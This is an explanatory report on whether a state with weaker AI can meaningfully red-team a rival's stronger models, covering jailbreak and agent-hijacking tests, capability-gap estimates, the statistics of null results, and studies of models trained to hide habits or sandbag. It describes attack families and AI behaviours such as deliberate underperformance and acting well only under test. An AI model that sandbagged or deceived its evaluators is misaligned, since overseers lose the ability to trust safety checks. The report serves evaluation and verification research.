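# Can a Technologically Lagging State Meaningfully Red-Team a Leading State's AI Models?

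## What is being asked, and how large is the gap between the states?

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to find out where it fails before someone with worse intentions does. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. AI companies red-team their own models before release, and a few governments now have teams that red-team both domestic and foreign models. If rival states ever agree to limit dangerous AI, each will want a way to check the other's models, and red-teaming is an obvious candidate. But one state will have the weaker AI industry, so its experts will have to probe a model stronger than any their own country can build.

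Suppose a leading state (the one whose best models are more capable) gives its strongest model to a delegation from a lagging state, whose own best model is about half a year behind. The delegation has a few weeks to determine whether the leading state's model is safe. The delegates will try prompts by hand. They will probably also bring their best home model as an attacker model, which writes large numbers of attacks on the model under test (the target model), and perhaps another as a judge model, which scores whether each attack worked. At the end, they report the failures they found or that they found none. The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI risk and have no such arrangement. How much a visit like this could prove depends on what the visitors look for, what access they have, and the capability gap, which is the difference in general ability between their models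 and the target.

### What red-teamers do, and who does it

Developers do most red-teaming, on their own models. Private testers such as METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can finish, do some of the rest. Governments also have testing institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency NIST. According to NIST, CAISI's remit covers both American and adversary systems and includes an order to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. So the leading state already tests the lagging state's models, and does so without asking permission. But Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report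 for the Washington think tank CNAS, counted only three published American assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all of them weeks or months late, and called for a classified adversarial testing programme at the Department of Energy.

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of tasks and yields a score, whereas a red-teamer changes the attack in response to what the model does and tries again. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies both methods to a model from a Beijing company. It tests for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document so that an AI assistant reading it carries out the attacker's task. CAISI started with 31 attacks that anyone can find online, and none of them ever hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to one model, trying one candidate at a time, and ran the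 search five times. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for more rounds than the other Chinese models in the test, but for fewer than the American ones. The fixed list alone would have given GLM-5.2 a perfect score without showing how long it could resist tailored attacks.

The search may also be harder for a lagging state, because AI models do much of the searching. Several experiments offer evidence on whether weaker models search worse.

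### Safeguards, abilities and hidden behaviour

Someone who asks whether a model is "safe" may mean three different things, and the tests for them have little in common.

One question is whether a model's safeguards hold. These are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving dangerous help, and an input that gets past them is a jailbreak. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the model refused most of them both times. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten multi-step tasks that involved building a working exploit for a known software flaw, with no malicious purpose stated, so the safeguards responded more to how a request was worded than to what it asked for.

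Another question is whether the model has dangerous abilities, even if it normally refuses to use them. Refusals get in the way of elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. CAISI tested the abilities of American models with the outer layer of filters switched off, and tested their safeguards with that layer on, as the public gets it. Unless the developer also switched off the filters for a foreign delegation, the delegation's results would mix ability with refusal. Elicitation also takes familiarity with the particular model. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

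The remaining aim is to catch deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that no user asked for. The model might lie about its work or evade restrictions. It might behave well only because it recognises the test (evaluation awareness), or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). A developer can also arrange sandbagging, and one in a rival state might have reasons to. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has chapters on abilities, hijacking and safeguards, but none on deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. This is probably the hardest of the three to test for, because testers can see whether a jailbreak produced the forbidden answer, but a model that behaves well only during tests looks the same to them as one that always behaves well.

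A tester's options depend on access. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the model's internals or retrain it. In one report, CAISI used both kinds, reaching the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services and running downloaded copies of the Chinese models on its own servers. It could download GLM-5.2 because the model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. AISI notes that people who have the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which makes an open-weight model's safeguards a weak barrier however well they hold up against prompts.

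The leading state therefore currently has more white-box access, although it needs it less. Most Chinese companies publish their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so American testers can download them and examine their internals. The strongest American models are available only through their developers' own services, where Chinese testers can only send prompts and read the responses.

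### How far behind is China?

The most direct measure of the gap between the two states is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. From 2023 through December 2025, when the data end, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

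Epoch AI has a newer figure for 2026, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index. This standard is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in as few as 5 percent of resampled data sets. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

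A lag between open and closed models is only a proxy for a lag between states. Alibaba sells access to some of its Qwen models without publishing them, and OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models. In spring 2026 the proxy was probably a good one. In Epoch's table, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview scored 150.2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. That could change if a Chinese company kept its best model to itself or an American one published a strong model, and a state may have models that appear in no public index.

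Government testers have mostly found a lag longer than four months, and a large part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it put the model about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied about two months, though CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the company's technical paper as acknowledging a gap of three to six. V4 Pro was nearly level with the American leaders on public mathematics contests. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, it scored 44 percent, against 60 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. Developers can train towards a public test more easily than a secret one. CAISI is the leading state's own agency and might prefer to find a large gap, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, which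 makes cherry-picking less likely. *How far behind are open models*, an independent analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

Hacking is the best-measured dangerous ability. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and on simulated corporate networks, where a model has to carry out a many-step attack by itself. GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the network that AISI reported in detail, it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI made little effort to draw out the Chinese models' full performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter, and it warns against extending the result to anything besides hacking.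 In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on its own cyber index at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

Chinese models have caught up with American ones in at least one area, but not across the board. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the newest American models in front-end coding on Arena, a public ranking site, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step network attack, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, so it doesn't refute the coding result. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the performance gap as around 3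 percent, but scores bunch together near the top of a test, so a small gap in scores can correspond to a lag of months. Kimi K2.6 was only 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index when Epoch put the open-weight lag at four to six months.

According to the latest reports, the gap is widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, suggests it could reach nine months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next flagship is behind schedule, and that Moonshot expects its six-month interval between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The causes are an American rule of 19 November on renting chips abroad and better defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.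 These reports rely on unnamed sources and concern models that don't exist yet, so they deserve less weight than the test results.

All these lags are measured from public release dates, but American companies often hold their best models back for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven. The two months are the author's personal estimate, but some upward adjustment is surely right. It matters most for inspection, because the unreleased model is the one a foreign inspector would most want to see. For late 2026, four months is a reasonable floor for the gap and seven a reasonable middle estimate, with nine or more for a model still inside an American lab.

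### What the months amount to

The size of the gap that a lag in months represents depends on the rate of progress. One common yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task (counted in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. For software work, time horizons double about every four months, according to the commentator scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. If the horizon doubles every D months, a model that lags by L months has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/D). With D at four, that factor is 2 for a four-month lag, about 3.4 for a seven-month lag, and about 4.8 for a nine-month lag. So if the target model can handle tasks that take a professional twelve hours, the delegation's home model can handle tasks of six hours with a four-month lag, about three and a half hours with a seven-month lag, and about two and a half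 hours with a nine-month lag.

The result is sensitive to the doubling time:

| Lag | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 7 months | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 9 months | 8.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

CAISI's scores allow a rough cross-check. CAISI rates models by which tasks they solve, on a scale similar to chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.5 1260, a 460-point gap that corresponds to about fourteen times the odds. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 60 percent of the time a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten. The difference is large but one of degree, and both models can solve many of the same tasks.

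Neither number measures skill at attacking a model, which differs from writing software, and the delegation has human experts too. Expressing the gap as a factor can also hide abilities that the weaker side lacks entirely. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on 41 exploit-writing tasks, where the most serious outcome was running code of the model's choosing on the target. The strongest American models achieved this on an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. In July 2026, a Chinese delegation that wanted to measure this ability in an American model would have had no Chinese open-weight model known to possess it.

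## What would a weaker tester's success or failure prove?

If a delegate from the weaker state gets the model to explain something it is supposed to refuse, and a colleague can repeat the result with the same prompt, the delegation has proved that the model has a flaw. The host's engineers can run the prompt themselves, so nobody has to trust the delegates' skill. But if the delegates try thousands of attacks and none work, the value of that result depends on how good they are, because a weak team testing a flawed model may well file the same report as a strong team testing a sound one.

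The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risk, warns against treating a lack of findings as evidence of low risk, because bugs often evade detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. A visiting team from a lagging state may be short of both.

### How much a null result is worth

Detection power is the chance that a given tester finds a flaw if one exists. Write p for the probability of a serious flaw before the test and d for the detection power, and assume for now that the tester never raises a false alarm. A null result can then come about in two ways. Either the model has a flaw and the tester missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the model has no flaw, which has probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw after a null result is

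p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Take a prior probability of 50 percent. If the tester has a detection power of 90 percent, a null result lowers the probability of a flaw to about 9 percent. If the tester's power is only 30 percent, it falls to about 41 percent, so weeks of work have barely changed anything. The starting point matters too:

| Detection power | Prior 20% | Prior 50% | Prior 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
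| 10% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 74% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

A rival government might well start by assuming an 80 percent probability that the model has a serious flaw. If a very good team then tested the model and found nothing, the probability would still be 29 percent.

In principle, a weak team can make up for low power by repeating the test. Ten independent tests with 30 percent power would all miss a flaw only about 3 percent of the time, so ten such null results would be stronger evidence than one from a tester with 90 percent power. But the tests must be independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adjusted in light of the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. A new trial means starting again with a different operator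 and no shared notes. Ten rounds by the same delegates with the same home model would miss mostly the same flaws.

### What a reproduced failure proves

The assumption of no false alarms is reasonable for a jailbreak that anyone can rerun, but less so for a claim such as "this model is underperforming on purpose", where testers often have to interpret a pattern. If the false-alarm rate is 10 percent and the prior probability of a flaw is 50 percent, an accusation from a tester with a 90 percent chance of detecting a real flaw raises that probability to 90 percent, while one from a tester with a 30 percent chance raises it to 75 percent. A weak tester's findings therefore also lose value when nobody can reproduce them.

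What a model's failure proves also depends on the question being tested. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain dangerous answer at all, one reproduced answer shows that it can, and Kaur notes that a null result is little evidence that it can't, however many prompts the testers send. If the question is whether this model's safeguards are worse than they should be, a tester who would have broken any model has learned little by breaking this one. Kaur therefore criticises the attack success rate as a measure of a test's worth, because it leaves out how often the same method beats acceptably safe models.

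A weaker team's success can be stronger evidence of bad protection than a stronger team's. Suppose, for illustration, that a very strong team breaks 90 percent of badly protected models and 60 percent of well protected ones, while a weak team breaks 30 percent and 3 percent. A break by the strong team multiplies the odds that a model is badly protected by 1.5, and a break by the weak team multiplies them by 10. If visiting testers with inferior tools get through in three weeks, many other people probably can too.

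### When testers do not know their own power

The delegates may have no idea whether their power is 30 or 90 percent. If they consider the two equally likely, one null result counts as if their power were 60 percent, and lowers a 50 percent prior probability that the model is flawed to 29 percent. A second independent null result lowers the probability less than it would if their power were known to be 60 percent. If the model is flawed, the first miss suggests that their power is 30 percent, in which case they will probably miss again. After two null results the probability is 20 percent, compared with 14 percent if their power were known.

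Null results are even weaker evidence if the testers' methods might be unable to find the flaw at all. If the delegates start with a 50 percent chance that a flaw exists, and see a one-in-five chance that the methods cannot find it, no number of null results will bring the probability of a flaw below about 17 percent, because repeating a test that cannot work adds no information.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a similar problem in testing for dangerous abilities. It ranks dangers by severity on a single scale and assumes that testers report the most severe one they demonstrated, so the report is a lower bound on the true danger. How far it falls short depends on the tests' sensitivity, r. If sensitivity is constant and the AI model's true level is a distance x above a danger threshold, the testers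 detect the crossing with probability 1 − e^(−rx). For an AI model one unit above the threshold, that is 86 percent with r = 2 and 39 percent with r = 0.5. If the testers have no tests above a certain severity, their estimate cannot rise past that point, and the error grows as models become more capable.

Bova and colleagues concede that measuring sensitivity accurately is usually hard. It seems especially hard for a lagging state, because its experts have the least practice building tests for abilities that none of their own models have.

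### Measuring power with planted flaws

Testers can measure how well they find flaws by attacking models in which someone else has planted known ones. Kaur borrows the term "positive control" for such a model and claims that AI laboratories routinely build them but almost never publish how often their testers found the flaw. Without that rate, nobody can judge how much it means when those testers find nothing.

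*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open-weight model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden habits and not to confess it. One habit was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied text openings for the target to continue. If those rates are taken as the chance of detecting a hidden habit, and the prior probability that a model has one is 50 percent, a null result lowers that probability to 39 percent with chat alone or 30 percent with the best tool.

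Success also varied a lot with the habit and with how it was planted in the model. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51 percent for the planting method that was easiest to detect and 22 percent for the hardest. In the easiest group, the agent noticed a bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16 when it could only chat with the model, and in eight when it had a tool that reads the model's internal features. A team's detection power therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of flaw, and a calibration exercise must include the kinds that its government worries about.

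These rates probably overstate how well a real inspector would do. The agent ran on a newer model than its target, the reverse of a lagging state's position. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planted habits may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow retraining changes only a small and readable part of a model. And since every model in the set had a planted habit, the exercise could not measure false alarms, which matter because an inspector whose accusations were mostly wrong would have trouble persuading the host.

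AISI ran a smaller exercise that did include innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one group prepared two models that deliberately underperformed on some tests and three innocent ones with odd habits meant to mislead. Testers who did not know which was which spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. They missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged all three innocent models. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they had two right.

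Taylor and colleagues say that their sample, ten models (including a practice round) and one team of testers, is too small to estimate a detection rate. A sealed calibration exercise between states would need to be much larger. If the delegates found five out of five planted flaws, their true detection rate could still be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show a rate of at least 90 percent, they would have to find 29 out of 29.

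Each way of planting the flaws has a drawback. The host could plant them in copies of the target model, but a host that wants an impressive null result has a reason to choose ones that are easy to find. The delegates could plant flaws in their own models, but they would then be measuring their power on the wrong target. The host could also give the delegates, without telling them, an older version of the target that still has a flaw the host's own testers found and the host later fixed. That flaw would be natural, although the host would still be choosing it. With any of these options, the target may behave better when it recognises a test, in which case the calibration overstates the testers' power.

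### Common failures and rare ones

For some questions, the tester's skill hardly matters. Anyone with access can send a fixed list of harmful requests and count the failures. According to Kaur, a model that passes all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used list, has a failure rate below one in 174, with 95 percent confidence. This holds for any tester, but only for requests like those on the list, and only if the requests are independent. Lists often contain many variations on the same template. With 25 variations per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, 520 requests provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones.

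Kaur also describes an exception to the rule that one failure outweighs a null result. Suppose the failure rate is either 1 percent or half a percent. A clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. A single failure in the same number of prompts also favours the lower rate, but multiplies the odds by only about 7, because at 1 percent the tester should have seen about five failures. Kaur therefore calls the clean run the stronger evidence. The exception is narrow, since it covers a case where the single failure is itself evidence for the lower rate.

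It also applies only to common failures. A model that gives catastrophic help once in 10,000 requests would pass the whole AdvBench list 95 percent of the time. Just doubling the odds that the true rate is 1 in 20,000 rather than 1 in 10,000 would take almost 14,000 independent prompts without a failure. A skilled search can do far better. Kaur calculates that if a single adaptive campaign would break 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, an unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure, at a failure rate of one in 1,000. These success rates are illustrative, but they show that the capability gap would matter most for rare failures, because testers have to search for them.

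Even a fixed list requires someone to grade the answers. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer systems by breaking into them, reports that red-teaming software often records a failed attack when it cannot grade an attempt, for example because the call returned an error or the model partly complied. This inflates the number of null results. Automatic graders also count harmless answers as successes, so a delegation should rerun and read every success before it accuses anyone. A lagging state faces a further problem because its judge model may be unable to assess whether an expert-level answer is correct.

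### Which attacker does the test stand in for?

Safeguards don't need to stop every conceivable attacker, so a tester's failure to break them is meaningful only relative to a particular attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore recommends that developers name the threat actors their safeguards are meant to stop.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) considers misuse by a lone novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer pays skilled people to get a set of harmful requests past its safeguards and records how long each takes. It then estimates whether that much extra effort would deter enough novices to keep the risk low. The argument requires red-teamers who are more competent on average than the novices, at least as well resourced, and well paid for succeeding. A government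 team with a budget, professional engineers and a domestic model six months behind the frontier should easily qualify. If it tries hard for weeks and fails, most lone criminals and small groups would probably fail as well.

Criminals don't have to find the jailbreak themselves. After release, far more people attack a model than any red team can employ, and one talented person can publish a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a field. Any novice can then copy it. Clymer and colleagues address this by having the red team continue for months after release and look for jailbreaks online and on black markets, and by giving the developer a month to fix what it finds. A delegation that goes home after three weeks can do none of this, so its null result goes out of date. So even when the worry is novices, the delegates have to be compared with the best attacker who is likely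 to publish, who is much more skilled than the average criminal.

The host can help by giving the delegates advantages that real attackers lack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this for red teams generally, because a bad actor may put in much more effort than a red team can. Clymer and colleagues would tell red-teamers how the safeguards work and, where an ordinary user would lose their account, impose a time penalty and let them continue. Such advantages might offset part of the capability gap, though it is hard to say how much.

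Weaker testers help less if the worry is an attacker with a frontier model, such as another state's intelligence service or someone who steals the target model. The testers would then be weaker than the attacker they are standing in for. They also help less if the worry is that the model itself deceives its testers, because it is more capable than anything they brought to test it.

Concealment by the leading state is a different problem, because the delegates may never see the model that matters. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem too. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (2022), explains in its safeguards glossary that it can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use when it finds no indications to the contrary, which is a null result. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared locations in some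 countries under inspection, it began to assess each country's nuclear programme as a whole instead of mainly its declared sites. It now draws the conclusion only for countries that have accepted an additional protocol, and only after evaluating all the relevant information it has. A delegation that tests only the model it receives is closer to the inspectors' position before that change.

### Four meanings of "meaningful"

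A lagging state's red-teaming could be meaningful in four different senses, and it could succeed in some while failing in others:

- It finds some failures. The team has to succeed only once, and others can check the result.
- It measures how often failures occur. This takes a representative set of requests, reliable grading and enough independent trials.
- It rules serious failures out. This takes high detection power for the flaws in question, and some way of knowing that the power is high.
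- It convinces the lagging state's own government, so that officials would act on the result.

Whether a government is convinced depends on its suspicions and what it stands to lose, as well as on the evidence. Kaur gives a formula for the evidence needed. If a regulator considers a missed flaw a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts at even odds, a null result must shift the odds by a factor of 100. If the test gives no false alarms, it must then have a 99 percent chance of detecting a flaw. A government that starts out 80 percent sure of a flaw would need a 99.75 percent chance. Officials who see a working jailbreak demonstrated don't need this calculation. But officials who badly want an agreement may also accept a null result that deserves little weight, and a leading state with something to hide might prefer to invite a weak team for that reason.

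## Do weaker AI attackers fail against stronger models?

Researchers can measure the disadvantage of attacking with a weaker model by having many AI models attack many others. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) did this with 22 attacker models and 29 targets, more than 600 pairs, and found that attacks fail much more often once the target is more capable than the attacker. If this result carries over to states, a lagging state's own model is a poor tool for testing a leading state's, and the study's formula gives a rough estimate of the disadvantage.

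The study first appeared in May 2025 as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*. The February 2026 revision, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, replaced "Laws" with "Trends" in the title. "Trends" fits better because the pattern has exceptions, and those exceptions matter for states.

### How the experiment worked

Every attacker tried to get forbidden answers to the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and copyright. There were four families of automated attack. In the first, the attacker model revises its prompt after each refusal. The second works the same way but follows several lines of revision at once. The third leads the target towards the request over a conversation, and the fourth rewords the request using known persuasion techniques. The attacker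 had up to 25 attempts at each request, and the request counted as broken if any attempt got the forbidden answer. The attack success rate is therefore the share of requests broken, which is higher than the share of single attempts that work.

Ordinary chat models often refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first retrained the attacker models to stop refusing. This requires access to a model's parameters, which a Chinese delegation would have for most Chinese models.

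Panfilov and colleagues compared the models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on subjects ranging from physics to law and psychology. Attackers' average success across the targets rose almost linearly with their scores. Success also correlated more closely with attackers' scores in the social sciences than in the natural sciences. The researchers connect this with persuasion, and they want developers to measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. A lagging state might therefore do better to attack with its most persuasive model than with the one that is best at mathematics. But models that do well in one subject mostly do well in the others too, so 22 attackers are weak evidence about which subject matters.

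### The curve and what it predicts

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the attacker's MMLU-Pro score is a and the target's is t, the gap between them is

gap = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[t / (1 − t)]

and Panfilov and colleagues fit the attack success rate with

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Taking the log of the odds spreads out high scores. Raising a model's score from 0.50 to 0.55 increases its odds of answering a question correctly by about a fifth, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 more than doubles them.

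When attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero, and log-odds of −0.79 correspond to a success rate of about 31 percent. An attacker at 0.80 facing a target at 0.90 has a gap of 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.19, which is a success rate of about 10 percent. With the roles reversed, the stronger model breaks about 65 percent of the weaker one's refusals. The formula gives these rates for other pairs:

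| Attacker's score | Target at 0.70 | Target at 0.80 | Target at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 31% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 54% | 31% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 65% | 31% |

The strongest attacker in the experiment scored only 0.62, so every row below the first extrapolates the curve beyond the attackers tested. An appendix has separate fits for each target, but they are only a partial check on the 1.73 figure because they come from the first version of the study and cover two of the four attack families.

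The height of the curve also depends on how the answers are scored. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which an attack translated requests into languages for which models have little training data. On the same 150 cases, the attack succeeded 96 percent of the time according to a scorer that looks for refusal phrases, 62.7 percent according to a fine-tuned scoring model and 2.7 percent according to a third scorer. Many of the supposed successes were harmless. Of 50 answers from one target, Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. A lenient scorer would raise the −0.79 in the formula, but it would distort the 1.73 less if it inflated all attackers' success rates equally. If weak attackers go off topic more often and are credited with more false successes, their true disadvantage is larger than the measured one.

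### Ten percent, fifty times

A delegation would send many requests, so even an attacker with a low success rate per request could succeed. If 50 requests were independent, an attacker with a 10 percent success rate could expect about five successes, and the chance that all 50 fail would be about 0.5 percent (0.9^50). An attacker with a 2 percent rate would still have a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

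The requests are not independent, though, and the effect on the tester depends on why. Differences in difficulty between requests help. If five of the 50 always succeeded and the other 45 never did, the average would still be 10 percent, but at least one success would be certain. A cause that all the requests share, such as a filter that recognises this attacker's way of writing, hurts. Suppose one target in ten has a weakness that lets the attacker through on every request, and the other nine have none. The average is again 10 percent, but the delegation now has only a one-in-ten chance of breaking the target in front of it, however many requests it sends. The true chance for a given visit lies somewhere between 10 and 99.5 percent, and it can't be worked out from the average alone.

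Which requests succeed also matters. In *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search for jailbreaks against Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and reached an average success rate of 34 percent. The rate was 100 percent for copyright, which a foreign government would have little reason to test, 77 percent for misinformation, 48 percent for cybercrime and zero for chemical and biological weapons.

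The delegates could also make more than 25 attempts per request. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 10 percent success rate after 25 attempts would mean about 0.4 percent per attempt, and 100 attempts would raise the rate to 34 percent. Real gains are probably smaller. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that success grows slowly, as a polynomial, when an attacker just draws more answers from the model, and exponentially only when the attacker also injects adversarial text into the prompt.

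A capability gap hampers the tester most when the target is well protected. If the target's safeguards hold an equally capable attacker to a 3 percent success rate, instead of the 31 percent on the curve, and the slope stays at 1.73, an attacker at 0.80 facing a target at 0.90 succeeds on about 0.8 percent of requests. Over 50 independent requests, the equal attacker has a 78 percent chance of at least one success and the weaker one about 32 percent. If the prior probability of such a weakness is 50 percent, finding no failures lowers it to 18 percent for the equal attacker but only to 41 percent for the weaker one. The weaker attacker would therefore still find plenty of failures in a poorly protected model, but finding none in a carefully protected one would be little evidence that the model is safe.

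### From models to states

Applying the curve to the United States and China requires converting a lag of several months into a difference in MMLU-Pro scores. The leading models of both countries now score close to the top of exams like this one, so the difference is small and hard to measure. If the Chinese attacker scored 0.87 and the American target 0.90, about the 3 percent gap in general performance that China Daily reported, the formula would give a success rate of 21 percent, not far below the 31 percent for models with equal scores.

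Small flaws in the exam can change the predicted success rate a good deal. If 5 percent of the answer keys were wrong, so that no model could score above 0.95 by being right, the same two scores would represent a gap of about 0.50 instead of 0.30, and the success rate would be 16 percent. CAISI's ability scale, which also works in log-odds but rests on harder tasks, puts 460 points between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, a gap of 2.65. Strictly speaking, the formula doesn't apply to that gap, because Panfilov and colleagues fitted the 1.73 to MMLU-Pro scores and CAISI's scale uses a different unit. If it did apply, the success rate would be about half a percent. Still, the range from half a percent to 21 percent runs from a useless attacker to a fairly good one. Until someone fits the curve again with current models and a harder test, it supports the claim that the weaker side's attacker does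 worse, but not a particular success rate for two states.

Some of the apparent effect of a target's ability may come from its developer's safety training. Panfilov and colleagues found that Meta's early Llama models were harder to break than their modest scores would suggest, probably because Meta had trained them to refuse very readily. A weak model with strict training can resist attacks better than a stronger one whose developer trained it less carefully. In most of the sample, the more capable targets also tend to be newer, and their developers had learned from earlier jailbreaks.

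### A contest in which ability hardly mattered

Evidence for that suspicion comes from a competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan, a company that organises contests in breaking AI models. People tried to attack a range of models in many situations. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but the correlation was weak. With an R² of 0.097, GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

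Davies credits most of the recent improvement to deliberate spending on filters and on training against jailbreaks. His team needed about 40 times as long to break one model as to break another released six months earlier, a far bigger jump than any in the trend in models' abilities. He has not seen evidence that the gains come mainly from smarter models recognizing attempts to misuse them, as some people expected when he entered the field.

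The results of the contest and the experiment can both be right, partly because a correlation usually weakens when it is measured over a narrower range of models. Suppose ability explained 64 percent of the differences in robustness across models ranging from small, old ones to the newest. Across models covering only a quarter of that range, with the same amount of unexplained variation, it would explain about 10 percent. Panfilov and colleagues' 29 targets probably cover a wider range than the models in the contest, so we should expect a weaker correlation in the contest, even if Davies is wrong about the cause.

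A more important reason is that the two studies vary different things. In the contest, roughly the same kind of people attacked every model, so the result bears on whether a more capable target is harder to break and has little to do with whether a more capable attacker breaks more. Panfilov and colleagues can answer the question about attackers better because they set many attackers against each target. All 22 attackers faced the same safeguards on a given target, so the developer's effort cannot explain why the stronger ones did better.

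A lagging state's own model will still probably be worse at attacking any given American model than an American model would be. But the contest casts doubt on the idea that the problem automatically gets worse with every new release. If an American company spends less on protecting its next model, the delegation's chances could improve even as the capability gap widens.

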